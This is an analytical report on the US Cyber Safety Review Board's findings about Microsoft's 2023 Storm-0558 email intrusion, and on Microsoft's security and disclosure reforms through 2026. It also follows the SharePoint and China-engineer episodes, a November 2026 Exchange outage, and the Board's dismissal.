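The Board also considered what would have happened if Microsoft had done things differently.

| If Microsoft had | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Kept rotating consumer keys by hand, finished automating the rotation, or set an alert for old keys | The 2016 key would no longer have worked in 2023 |
| Avoided or caught the flaw that let consumer keys open work mail | The hackers could not have read mail at the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other organization |
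| Checked for tokens that did not match the way its own system made them | Microsoft would probably have stopped or detected the intrusion itself |
| Used the login safeguards that other providers had | These could have blocked or exposed the hackers' method |
| Kept the right logs | Microsoft might know how and when it lost the key, although the logs alone would not have stopped the theft |

The Board is too confident that an alert about old keys would have led Microsoft to retire them. Somebody would have had to act on the alert, and Microsoft had already decided to keep old keys because replacing them had caused an outage.

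Rotation would have made the 2016 key useless. But if the hackers still had a way to reach Microsoft's keys, they could have stolen the next one. The Board suggested replacing keys about once a month, which would force hackers to steal each new key and risk discovery each time.

Fixing the mail flaw would have protected the 22 organizations but not the 503 personal accounts, because the 2016 key worked on those accounts even without the flaw.

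The best single safeguard was probably checking the token used at each login against a record of issued tokens, because this would have exposed a forgery regardless of the key's age or how the hackers got it. Microsoft's analysts made much the same comparison in June 2023, but only after the State Department contacted the company, when the hackers had already been reading mail for a month.

Two other practices on the Board's list would have limited or exposed the forgery. If each customer had a separate key, a thief who stole one key could have opened only one organization's mail. Some providers also put a hidden mark in their tokens so they can detect forgeries that lack it. The Board acknowledged that skilled hackers might notice the mark and copy it.

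The case for bound tokens is weaker. A bound token works only for a particular request or connection, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere. The Board wrote that every practice on its list would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion, but someone who holds the signing key can forge a token and bind it to their own connection. In 2023, bound tokens would mainly have saved investigators the days they spent on the theory that hackers had copied genuine tokens. They might have helped more in 2021, when Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network by replaying an engineer's token.

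### What Google, Amazon and Oracle told the Board

For its third ground, the Board compared Microsoft with its rivals. Operation Aurora had shown in 2009 that Chinese hackers were targeting login systems. The Board found that other providers had since redesigned their login systems with this threat in mind.

| Provider | Safeguard | Obstacle for a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Records as many of its credentials as possible in a database when it issues them, rotates keys automatically where it can, and accepts unrecorded tokens for a shorter time than before | The database has no entry for a forged credential |
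| Amazon Web Services | Gives each customer separate keys for each user or role, derives narrower signing keys from them, and has every request signed for one specific action | Someone who intercepts a request can only repeat it |
| Oracle | Has each customer sign every request with that customer's own pair of keys | One customer's stolen key does not open another customer's account |

The Board's only source for each row is a briefing by the company concerned, and the Board doesn't report testing any of the safeguards. The three companies had an interest in sounding secure to a panel that was reviewing their competitor. Microsoft apparently had no chance to challenge their claims. According to the U.S. Congress record of the June 2024 hearing, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, did not believe the Board had shared those claims with Microsoft, though he said he could be wrong.

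The comparison is also uneven. Google is the closest match because it runs logins and email for both individuals and organizations. The safeguards at Amazon and Oracle concern signed requests to cloud services, which is a different problem from letting users open their mailboxes in a browser. The Board compared designs but did not report how often hackers had broken into the other providers.

The comparison shows that the safeguards were feasible, because at least one major provider already used each of the eight practices that the Board recommended for login systems. Amazon publishes instructions for its signing method, so outsiders can examine the design without relying on what the company told the Board.

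### From errors to culture

The Board conceded that any one of Microsoft's failings "might be understandable" by itself. Taken together, it wrote, they pointed to a failure of the company's controls, its governance and its culture around security. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. After the attacks on Google in 2009 and RSA in 2011, Microsoft had good reason to expect hackers to go after its signing keys.
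2. It nevertheless stopped rotating its consumer keys, put off automating the process, kept an old login system without redesigning it, and connected a compromised laptop to its network.
3. Other large providers faced the same threat and built better defenses.
4. So many failures are unlikely to be a coincidence. They probably have a common cause, which is that Microsoft regularly ranked security below other goals.

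One weakness in the Board's argument is that the failures are less separate than they look. The lack of manual rotation, automatic rotation and an alert were all problems with one neglected key system. The mail system lacked a check because developers misunderstood what a software library did, a different kind of mistake that also happens at companies that take security seriously.

The Board's conclusion also has a selection problem. Investigators who start from a successful intrusion will always find that every safeguard in its path was missing or failed, because otherwise it wouldn't have succeeded. *Investigating safety culture*, from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, cautions that a bad outcome is not always evidence of a poor safety culture. To show that Microsoft failed unusually often, the Board would have needed to know how many similar dangers the company had caught and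 how its rivals did. Its comparison of providers provides only a small part of that information.

The argument can also become circular if investigators infer a bad culture from a company's errors and then use that culture to explain the errors. Specialists disagree about how useful the idea is to accident investigators. Strauch (2015), in *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?*, observed that few studies had established links between safety culture and other factors. By contrast, *Studying organisational cultures and their effects on safety* (2006) argues that the material collected by inquiries into major accidents can give insight into an organization's culture, and uses the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle disaster as an example.

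Avoiding this circular reasoning requires evidence of the culture other than the errors themselves. British rail investigators look for it in interviews about why people acted as they did, and in the content and tone of internal audits and staff briefings.

The Board reported that Microsoft stopped rotating its keys after an outage, but not who decided this, how dangerous those people thought it was, or what the engineers worked on instead. Its report cites Microsoft's briefings and written answers many times, but no footnote that identifies its source refers to an internal audit, a budget or an interview with the people who stopped the rotation.

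Better evidence of that kind appeared in June 2024. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported that Microsoft had long known about a flaw that Russian hackers later used in the SolarWinds campaign, and had refused to address it despite a warning from an employee who later left. At the June hearing, Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, quoted another former employee as saying that people at Microsoft got promoted for releasing "the new shiny thing" rather than for fixing security bugs.

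The whistleblower's account gives a reason, missing from the Board's argument, why sensible people in different teams would all neglect security. Former employees can have grievances, and the flaw was unrelated to the 2016 key. But Microsoft did not dispute the account, which fits the Board's conclusion well.

The Board had weaker support for its claim that Microsoft had "drifted away" from its earlier principles. It quoted a 2002 email in which Bill Gates, the company's founder, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. But at least one of the weaknesses is about as old as those principles, because Microsoft's consumer login system dates from around the time of the email or earlier and had never had automatic key rotation before the intrusion.

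Smith denied at the hearing that there had been any drift. He thought that as Microsoft hired more security specialists, other employees had come to believe they could leave security to them. He may be right, but that belief would still be a weakness in Microsoft's culture.

The 2021 decision to pause key rotation is the best evidence for the Board's view. A careful company might well have paused it after the outage, but Microsoft left it paused for two years while knowing that state hackers stole signing keys. This shows a failure of governance, regardless of who made the decision or what they believed. It is harder to say whether governance failed across the company.

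### Why the Board counted the late correction

On its face, Microsoft's six-month delay in correcting the September blog post is evidence about how the company communicates. The delay didn't make a signing key easier to steal, and lawyers may have had more to do with it than engineers. To their credit, the engineers kept investigating after the post had announced that the investigation was over.

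Silvers told Pell and colleagues that the post concerned the Board because it could give customers unfounded confidence that Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability. Microsoft's failure to correct the post promptly led the Board to ask questions about the company's security culture.

This reason is sound, within limits. If customers base their precautions on what a provider tells them, keeping them accurately informed is part of the provider's security work.

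The delay suggests a habit that also appears in the decision about key rotation. In both cases Microsoft avoided an immediate problem, an outage or an embarrassment, and left customers with a risk they could not see. The parallel is imperfect because outages hurt customers too. The delay also doesn't show that Microsoft spent too little on security.

The Board had unusually direct evidence for this ground. It had to rely on Microsoft's account of what happened to the company's keys in 2021, but it observed the delay itself, asked about it repeatedly and received some of the answers in writing.

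### What the Board wanted providers to disclose

The Board made 25 recommendations. Seven of them, numbered 14 to 20, concern what cloud providers tell governments, customers and victims:

- **14. Report state intrusions.** US cloud providers should report to the US government every incident in which they suspect that hackers affiliated with a state have targeted their infrastructure or corporate systems, even if no rule requires it. The government should consider writing this duty into its contracts.
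- **15. Say what is not known.** When providers begin to investigate an incident, they should be open with US agencies, customers and other stakeholders about what they know and what they do not know.
- **16. Correct errors promptly.** Providers should correct significant factual inaccuracies in their statements to the public or to customers as they discover them.
- **17. Publish cloud vulnerabilities.** Providers should commit to disclosing all vulnerabilities through the CVE catalog, including those that customers don't have to fix. They should help to adapt a related catalog of types of weakness to the cloud.
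- **18. Send alerts that people recognize.** Providers, the government and the makers of phone software should develop an "amber alert" for serious cases, such as a system message on a victim's phone, that people will not mistake for a phishing email.
- **19. Make sure that victims know.** Providers should identify compromised accounts that pose a higher risk to national security, check that the owners have received the warning, and tell them how to protect themselves and what to do next.
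- **20. Connect victims with help.** Providers and the government should create ways, and incentives, to put victims in touch with the right agencies, foreign partners and other victims, so that they don't all investigate separately.

Under recommendation 14, providers would have to report even a suspected intrusion, whether into their own email or a customer's. But the report would go to the government, which would not have to publish it. Recommendation 15 applies to the general public only if "other stakeholders" includes the public.

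Recommendation 16 calls for correcting "significant" inaccuracies rather than "material" ones; Microsoft had used the word "material" to explain why its errors did not matter. It also calls for providers to correct an error "promptly" when they discover it rather than wait for the end of an investigation. The Board did not define "significant" or "promptly," so their meaning is open to dispute.

Recommendation 17 is the furthest from what the industry was doing. The Board says customers could use even the entries for flaws they can do nothing about to compare the security of their suppliers, though providers can object that such entries would fill up the catalog. Under the recommendation, Microsoft would have registered the validation error that Storm-0558 exploited.

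Outsiders can check whether a provider registers its flaws and corrects its posts once an error has come to light. They usually can't tell whether it has reported a suspected state intrusion to the government, or whether it is still hiding an error it has found.

The other 18 recommendations are mostly about security itself. The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a reform plan with deadlines, hold leaders at all levels accountable for it, and consider delaying new features until security had substantially improved. It asked all providers to make security logs free and keep them for at least six months, to log every access to signing keys, and to keep those records for at least two years after a key expires. It also said that large companies should check whether firms they acquire have been hacked, and that CISA should verify each year which safeguards the major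 providers use and publish the results, naming any that refuse to answer. The remaining recommendations concern technical standards for logins and FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services for its agencies.

### Anonymous sources

Of the report's 179 footnotes, 45 contain only the word "Anonymized," and the Board doesn't explain why. Readers can't judge what these sources knew or what interest they had. This matters for some of the Board's claims. One of the two sources for its doubtful claim that Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on June 24 is anonymous, and so is the only source for its statement that the hackers may have taken other keys.

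The most damaging findings rest on Microsoft's own statements to the Board, not on anonymous sources. Microsoft said it had stopped rotating its keys, had no alert for old ones, and had found no crash dump containing the 2016 key. Companies seldom invent facts like these about themselves. They may leave out worse ones, in which case the Board's criticism would be too mild.

### Rivals as judges and as witnesses

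Smith told Congress that it was probably a mistake to put people who work for a company's competitors on a board that reviews the company. He said he was less worried about how this review had gone than about where people might take the process next.

Heather Adkins of Google recused herself, and none of the twelve Board members who took part in the review worked for a rival cloud provider. CISA counted four recusals, while ProPublica counted six. ProPublica's count included three private-sector members and three federal officials, whose agencies sent replacements. Those replacements may explain the difference. At the June hearing, Magaziner said that Microsoft's competitors had been recused from the findings and recommendations.

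Dmitri Alperovitch, who replaced Adkins as deputy chair, had co-founded CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike competes with Microsoft in security software and was among the organizations the Board consulted. Government ethics lawyers had reviewed all twelve members and found no conflict of interest.

It would be hard to remove such connections altogether. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that a board whose members had no potential conflicts would know so little about the systems it investigated that its work would be nearly meaningless (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). He recommended a core of full-time members, and substitutes with similar expertise for anyone who had to step aside.

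The better complaint is that the Board used Google's account of its own defenses as a standard for judging Microsoft, even though recusal kept Google out of the deliberations. The Board could have met this objection by showing Microsoft its rivals' claims or by asking independent engineers to check them.

### Midnight Blizzard, SolarWinds and the government's own part

The Board counted the Midnight Blizzard intrusion against Microsoft, though it acknowledged that investigating the case was outside its remit. It relied on what Microsoft had published and mentioned only that the hackers had got in and what they had reached, so its account describes just another bad outcome.

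Microsoft's guidance of January 2024 would have been better evidence for this point. The hackers used an old test account and an old test application that, like the 2016 key, still worked because nobody had dealt with them.

The Board never reviewed the SolarWinds campaign, although President Biden had told it to start there. Silvers told ProPublica that others had already studied the attack closely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, at first disagreed and drafted a recommendation that the Board do the review. After the department objected, the office accepted two documents in place of a Board review. These were the Board's Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes, and a secret National Security Council review that the office had not read.

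Senator Ron Wyden suspected that the Board had avoided reviewing SolarWinds because a review would have exposed serious negligence by the government. The department rejected the idea that studying SolarWinds would have exposed Microsoft's failings in time, saying the two incidents were quite different. That argument is reasonable for the consumer keys, but ProPublica's reporting suggests that a thorough review could have shown, years earlier, how Microsoft handled warnings about its login software.

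The Board found that the government's own security requirements did not consistently demand sound handling of keys and tokens, so federal agencies had bought Microsoft's service under rules that did not reliably cover the weaknesses Storm-0558 used. The Board addressed this with recommendations about FedRAMP, in much milder language than it used for Microsoft. Eight of its twelve members were federal officials, which raises the question of whether it was as hard on the government as on the company, though that does not make its findings about Microsoft less accurate.

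### Can any company keep state hackers out?

Mike Ezell, a Republican from Mississippi, said at the June hearing that "breaches are inevitable," although he added that some of Microsoft's failures seemed avoidable. State hackers have time and money, and need only one way in. Google, whose defenses the Board praised, had been a victim of Operation Aurora.

The Board concluded that the Storm-0558 intrusion should not have succeeded. It did not claim that a better-run Microsoft would never be breached. It also held up Google as a good example because of the changes Google made after its own breach. Microsoft had the same warning from other companies' breaches years before Storm-0558 first forged a token to access a government mailbox.

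Storm-0558 would have kept trying despite better safeguards. When the stolen key stopped working, the group almost immediately began sending phishing messages to get back into the same mailboxes. But phishing gives the victim's own security staff a chance to notice and, unlike a forged token, works only if the victim makes a mistake.

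## June 2024 to 2026: what Microsoft changed and how it has disclosed since

Ten weeks after the government released the Board's report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised Congress that the company would carry out every recommendation that applied to it. Microsoft has since reported moving its signing keys into protected hardware. It has also tied some executive pay to security and begun to disclose cloud flaws that it used to fix without telling anyone. It corrects itself faster than it did in 2023, but in two cases in July 2025 outsiders revealed the problem first.

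### What Smith accepted and what he disputed

Smith testified on June 13, 2024. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's record, he accepted responsibility for every finding and apologized to the people affected. He said 16 of the Board's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft, four to Microsoft alone and 12 to all cloud providers. He promised to carry out all 16, along with 18 security objectives Microsoft had set for itself.

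He was specific about some failures. When asked why Microsoft had taken so long to offer free security logs, he said the company had focused on the cost of keeping them and that he wished it had moved faster.

Under questioning, Smith also disputed points that he had just accepted. The Board had criticized Microsoft because a customer discovered the intrusion. When Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, raised this, Smith replied, "That's the way it should work," arguing that no single organization can see everything. Thompson said that the government paid Microsoft to find the culprits. Smith later conceded to Anthony D'Esposito, a New York Republican, that Microsoft would have wanted to notice the intrusion first.

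Smith's general point is fair, and Microsoft itself had found Chinese hackers in American utilities' networks. But it is a poor defense here, because in this case the hackers were signing tokens with Microsoft's own key, and only Microsoft had the records showing that it had never issued those tokens.

Smith also denied that Microsoft had drifted from its old security principles and objected to competitors sitting on the Board. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described him as accepting responsibility at times while deflecting criticism of the company's practices.

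At the end Thompson asked for four commitments, and Smith agreed to each:

- to be open with customers about vulnerabilities, including those in cloud products
- to be open with them about investigations, including the root cause and the scope of the impact
- to set benchmarks and time frames for the reforms
- to evaluate openly the risks of doing business in adversarial nations

His one condition on the first two was that Microsoft would keep sensitive details from adversaries. The condition is reasonable, but Microsoft decides which details are sensitive.

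### The warnings before SolarWinds

On the morning of the hearing, ProPublica published the account of Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer who said he found a serious flaw in 2016 while researching an attack on a large technology company. The flaw let a hacker who broke into an organization's own login server steal its signing key and forge logins to cloud services.

Harris said he repeatedly pressed Microsoft to address the weakness and that it rebuffed him each time. ProPublica reported that he personally warned some of the most sensitive customers and oversaw the fix for the New York Police Department. He left Microsoft in August 2020. Within months, US officials confirmed the SolarWinds campaign, in which Russian hackers used the flaw to take data from federal agencies, including the one that maintains the nuclear stockpile.

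Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said Smith had told the Senate in 2021 that Microsoft's security staff learned of the flaw only when a public paper described it in 2017. Magaziner asked whether Smith would now agree that this was incorrect. Smith answered that he had been at the White House that morning and had not read the article.

He gave Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, a fuller reply. He said the Russians had got in through a SolarWinds product rather than a Microsoft one, and that the weakness was in SAML, an industry standard for passing logins between systems. He also complained that someone had timed the article for the hearing.

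The first defense doesn't address the accusation, which concerned what the hackers did after they got in. The second is better, since one company can't repair a shared standard alone. But Microsoft could have warned its own customers, and the work for the New York police shows that it had something useful to tell them.

### What the Secure Future Initiative added

Microsoft widened the Secure Future Initiative after the Midnight Blizzard intrusion and again after the Board's report. Smith said that by June 2024 the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, or about 15 percent of the company's employees, were working on it. Some had moved from other projects, and he told Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, that other work might have slowed or stopped as a result, though he knew of no change to revenue projections.

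For the 16 most senior executives, one-third of the individual performance part of the annual bonus now depends on security alone. When Magaziner asked how large the individual part was, Smith guessed 15 to 20 percent of cash pay. By that estimate, security determines 5 to 7 percent of their cash pay, and a smaller share of their total pay once stock is counted.

Magaziner also suggested letting Microsoft take back bonuses, because a security lapse may come to light years later, as the 2021 pause in key rotation did. Smith replied that the company was still working out the details.

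In October 2024 Microsoft told shareholders that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures. His bonus was $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose by 63 percent, to $79.1 million, mostly because of stock awards.

Microsoft placed deputy chief information security officers in every part of the company. One deals only with acquired companies, like the one whose engineer brought a compromised laptop into Microsoft's network. Until then, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft used monitoring tools to check acquisitions "where applicable," and its auditors could choose whether to follow up.

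Thompson had asked for an ombudsman who would make sure that someone acted on employees' warnings. Smith instead offered the deputies, who can pass on a warning like Harris's but work within the management that may have reasons to ignore it.

**Signing keys.** In June 2024 Microsoft was still moving its consumer and enterprise login systems to hardware security modules. It announced in its first progress report, in September 2024, that both systems now created and stored their keys in these modules and replaced the keys automatically. In April 2025 it said it had also moved the service that signs consumer tokens to machines that encrypt their memory while running.

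The most important changes in the program are automatic rotation of signing keys and their storage in hardware modules. Automatic rotation would have retired the 2016 key long before Storm-0558 used it, and a key that never leaves a hardware module should not end up in a crash dump. Outsiders can partly check the rotation from Microsoft's public lists of keys, as Wiz did in 2023, but they can't see how the company stores the private keys.

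### Who measured the results

Microsoft measured them. In the online summary of its July 2026 progress report, Microsoft names no outside auditor for any of these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs of users and devices with multifactor authentication that resists phishing | 99.97 percent |
| Unused applications removed | 1.4 million |
| Resources no longer open to public access | More than 732,000 |
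| Software pipelines prevented from using unapproved package sources | 83 percent |
| Ways of detecting an intruder added under the program | More than 350 |
| Full-time employees who completed security training | More than 99 percent |

Removing unused applications addresses a weakness that Midnight Blizzard exploited when it reached executives' mail through an old test application. The 99.97 percent login figure is harder to judge. Midnight Blizzard needed only one account without a second factor, so the remaining 0.03 percent matters most. Microsoft's summary doesn't give the number of pairs or make clear whether the count includes test accounts like the one the hackers used.

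The count of detections is at least consistent over time. Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report* put it at more than 200 for the second report, in April 2025. But the count measures how many detections Microsoft has built, not how many intrusions they would catch. Training completion rates have a similar limitation, because a company can have almost everyone complete a course and still reward managers for shipping features.

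Microsoft began mapping its security work to the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, in its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report*. This helps customers compare that work with their own programs, though Microsoft still supplies the evidence.

Smith told the committee that a third party would give Nadella and the company's directors an independent assessment of progress when they set executives' bonuses. Microsoft's July 2026 summary does not mention this assessment. Publishing even a short version of it would do more for the program's credibility than publishing another percentage.

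Geller (2026) reviewed the program in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, written for the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive in September 2026. He reported that Microsoft had overhauled its approach to security after a decade of embarrassing hacks, and that its leaders said they were seeing results. Those leaders are well placed to judge, but their bonuses depend on the program's results.

Senator Ron Wyden was unconvinced, and in September 2025 he asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Microsoft over RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s that Windows still accepted by default for some logins. Hackers had exploited it in a 2024 attack on Ascension, a hospital chain. Wyden's staff had urged Microsoft to warn customers in plain language, but in October 2024 Microsoft published a technical blog post. It also promised an update to disable RC4, which it had not released when Wyden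 wrote 11 months later. The program's stated principles include products that are secure by default, so this was a fair test of it, and Microsoft was slow. In December 2025 Microsoft said it would turn RC4 off by default by the middle of 2026.

### Cloud flaws and free logs

Microsoft made two changes to what it routinely discloses. First, it now gives "critical" cloud vulnerabilities an entry in the CVE catalog even when customers have nothing to install. It announced this policy in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), two weeks after Smith's testimony. An extra column in Microsoft's online guide shows whether customers have to act, so administrators can filter out entries that need no work.

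The change followed new rules for the CVE catalog, which encourage companies to publish any flaw that could cause significant harm. Cybersecurity Dive listed it as one of three reforms in 2024. The others were publishing the type of programming weakness behind each flaw and releasing the data in a format that customers' software can read.

People had complained about Microsoft's disclosures for years. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft* reported that Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, had accused Microsoft of "silently" patching a flaw his researchers had found in its Azure cloud platform and of playing down the risk.

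Under the new policy, Microsoft has published entries that customers probably would not have seen before. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Quietly Patches 8 Critical Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2026) counted eight critical advisories on one day in May 2026, for products including Entra ID, the login system for work accounts. Five had the maximum severity score of 10. The article described the larger issue as visibility rather than immediate panic.

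However, the Board had asked for all cloud vulnerabilities, while the policy covers only those Microsoft considers critical. Customers cannot see what it leaves out. Even the validation error that Storm-0558 exploited might not have qualified, because it was useless to anyone without a stolen key. I suspect Microsoft would publish it today, after so much criticism, but the policy doesn't guarantee that.

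Microsoft also set a goal of halving the time it takes to fix cloud vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Setting the standard for vulnerability response* measures that time from the date the company confirms a flaw. Customers usually can't check the result, because only Microsoft and the person who reported the flaw know that date.

Smith told the committee that Microsoft also now kept logs for six months for all three tiers of its enterprise products, and gave customers access at no extra cost. The previous default for standard customers was 90 days. The change doesn't help people with personal accounts. It is the easiest of the reforms to check, because any administrator can search for an old entry.

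| The Board's recommendation | What Microsoft did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all cloud vulnerabilities in the CVE catalog | Publishes the ones it rates critical | Partly met |
| Provide security logs free and keep them for at least six months | Does so for enterprise products | Met for organizations |
| Publish a reform plan with deadlines | Publishes progress reports; the July 2026 summary sets one deadline, in 2029, for encryption that resists quantum computers | Partly met |
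| Replace signing keys often and keep them in isolated systems | Reports having done both | Rotation can be checked in part, storage cannot |
| Report every suspected state intrusion to the government | Works with the FBI and CISA, but such reports are confidential | Cannot be checked |

Smith had told Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, that Microsoft would publish deadlines, but that it would first have to discuss with CISA how much detail to give, since people in Moscow could read the plan too. That is a good reason to leave out technical details, but completion dates would give hackers little help.

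### July 2025: the SharePoint patch that did not hold

A harder test of Microsoft's promises about vulnerabilities and investigations soon came with SharePoint Server, the version of its file-sharing system that organizations run on their own machines. At a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, a researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel showed how to take over a SharePoint server by combining two flaws. One let an outsider skip the login, and the other let them run their own code on the server.

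Microsoft released patches for both on July 8 and did not list either flaw as under attack. The patches were incomplete, and hackers found ways around them. On July 18 Eye Security, a Dutch company, noticed hackers breaking into servers on a large scale. It eventually counted more than 400 compromised systems. The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had also been a victim of the SolarWinds campaign.

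Microsoft responded quickly once Eye Security had raised the alarm:

- **July 19:** It warned customers of active attacks on vulnerabilities that the July update had "partially addressed."
- **July 20 and 21:** It released new patches, first for the two newer versions of the software and then for the 2016 version.
- **July 22:** It attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China, and dated the first attempts to July 7, the day before its original patches.

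The same day, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the first fix had not worked.

Microsoft handled this much better than the September post. It acknowledged that the patch was incomplete in its first warning, 11 days after releasing the patch, without waiting until it understood everything. "Partially addressed" is a mild description of a patch that left servers open to takeover, but an administrator who read it would have known that installing the July update was not enough.

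Patching alone was not enough, because the hackers had stolen servers' machine keys. A SharePoint server uses these keys to sign data that it later trusts, so a thief who has them can forge that data and get back in after the owner patches the server. Microsoft told customers to replace the keys. Because customers could do this themselves, a prompt and complete warning was more valuable than in 2023, when they could do nothing about a forged token.

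Microsoft's earlier work on the patches was weaker. It had known of the flaws since May, but its tests did not reveal that the patches could be bypassed. For ten days, customers who installed them on July 8 had good reason to think they were protected. Microsoft may have thought so too, so this looks like an engineering failure rather than a lack of candor.

### July 2025: engineers in China

On July 15, 2025, the week before the SharePoint warning, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems of the US Defense Department. The engineers had no direct access to the systems, so they told American "digital escorts" with security clearances which commands to enter. Some escorts lacked the technical skill to recognize a harmful command, according to people who had worked in the program.

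Microsoft at first defended the escort system, telling ProPublica that it had disclosed the system to the government and that its staff and contractors followed government requirements. Three days after the article, a spokesman announced that engineers based in China would no longer provide technical help for the Defense Department's cloud services. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department had sent Microsoft a letter of concern and would require an outside audit.

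Microsoft had followed the practice for nearly a decade and changed it within three days of its becoming public. The speed is welcome, but it suggests that the practice was not hard to end and that Microsoft acted because of the publicity rather than any new assessment of the risk.

What Microsoft had told the government is less clear than its first statement implied. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that the company had submitted to the department in February 2025. The plan described escorted access but did not mention foreign engineers, in China or elsewhere. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, said he had not known about the arrangement. Microsoft may have explained it to other officials. Even so, the plan left out who was being escorted, which is what a security reviewer would most want to know.

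Smith could have disclosed in June 2024 that engineers in China supported American defense systems. The committee's chairman, Mark Green, a Tennessee Republican, asked him to describe Microsoft's current position in China. Smith talked about data centers for multinational companies and about an engineering team that Microsoft was shrinking, with 700 or 800 people offered the chance to move abroad, but he did not mention the defense work. The omission may not have been deliberate, since Green's question was broad and Smith had little time. But Smith also promised Thompson that day that Microsoft would evaluate such risks openly, and the public learned of this one from journalists 13 months later.

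Nobody has shown that a Chinese engineer misused the system. The Board's recommendations deal mainly with what companies say after an intrusion, and they would not clearly have required Microsoft to disclose a risky arrangement that had not yet led to one.

### November 2026: the email outage

On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online lost access to their mailboxes. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) called it one of the biggest and most public outages in the history of Microsoft 365, the subscription service that includes Exchange Online. No hackers were involved, but the outage shows how Microsoft now explains a failure it cannot hide.

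Microsoft apologized the next morning and promised a full report. *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026) noted that more than 30 hours after the investigation began, the company still had not estimated when it would fully resolve the problem. It was watching a backlog of delayed messages to make sure they all went through.

A preliminary report followed on November 16 and put the outage at 23 hours and 50 minutes. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026), Microsoft blamed the combination of a software fix for the gateways that connect users to their mail, a change in how it routed traffic from its Teams chat and meeting service, and a loss of server capacity. Microsoft had begun rolling out the fix more than three months earlier without trouble.

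Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), in its final version dated November 20, instead attributes the incident to a hidden Windows defect that made servers stop responding under heavy load. The defect was present only in a configuration that Exchange Online used. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, the Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft wrote that the service would normally have coped with all three at once. This explanation is compatible with the earlier one if the gateway fix introduced or exposed the defect.

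The final report also contained worse news for customers. On the day of the preliminary report, Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) had assured readers that their email wasn't lost, though it advised them to check that important messages had arrived. Six days later, Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) quoted a report by the news site Neowin that some messages had never reached their recipients and that Microsoft had described previously undisclosed failures.

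Microsoft published a first explanation within four days of the start of the outage and a fuller, less flattering one four days later. It labeled the first report preliminary and replaced it when it knew more. This is close to what the Board had wanted for the September post, which Microsoft took 188 days to correct.

An outage is much easier to be candid about than an intrusion. Millions of people had noticed this outage, Microsoft's engineers could study their own servers, and there was no hacker who might learn from the report. Customers with a claim to compensation also needed to know how long it had lasted. No outside body reviewed the outage, so the final explanation is Microsoft's own.

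The outage could also affect security if it makes engineers reluctant to make changes that might interrupt the service. They could put off key rotation again, as Microsoft did after the 2021 outage, though customers now know to watch the published list of keys.

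## 2025 and 2026: the Board's dismissal and the bills to replace it

In January 2025, at the start of Donald Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. They were reviewing Salt Typhoon, the Chinese-linked hacking of US telephone networks, and never published findings. The department has not announced new members. In the autumn of 2026, lawmakers introduced two bills to create a successor to the board, but neither has left committee.

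### The unfinished Salt Typhoon review

*Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), citing the news site Defense One, reports that the department presented the dismissals as a way to cut costs. The savings were probably small, since the Board's charter provided for few full-time staff and many of its members already drew a federal salary.

In May 2025 four Democratic senators told Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, in a letter that the review "was effectively terminated on January 20, 2025," the day of Trump's inauguration. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports that the four, Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin, wanted the Board back. Wyden had also asked for the Microsoft review in 2023.

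Salt Typhoon would have been harder to review than Storm-0558, because the Board would have needed several telephone companies to explain their failures and couldn't compel any of them to answer. The review might have produced much less than the Microsoft one, but without it, nobody outside the companies and the government has an independent account of what went wrong.

Congress is still working on a response. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) describes a proposal that Warner and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made in September 2026, nearly two years after the hacks. The proposal would create a group of government and industry representatives to write voluntary security practices. The group could give good advice, but the companies involved would know far more about the failures than the public does.

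### Who explains a failure now

Without the Board, organizations mostly investigate themselves. Over six days in November 2026, Microsoft's email outage coincided with failures at the Federal Aviation Administration, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency. Officials did not link any of them to hackers. Hanson found that each organization had explained its own failure, and that no federal agency had published an account examining them together.

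The FAA's case shows the difficulty of relying on a contractor whose knowledge investigators need but who has an interest in what they conclude. The FAA halted departures nationwide after trouble spread through its air traffic control centers, and it is investigating alongside L3Harris, its network contractor. L3Harris had been installing a new router at one of the two sites that the FAA linked to the trouble.

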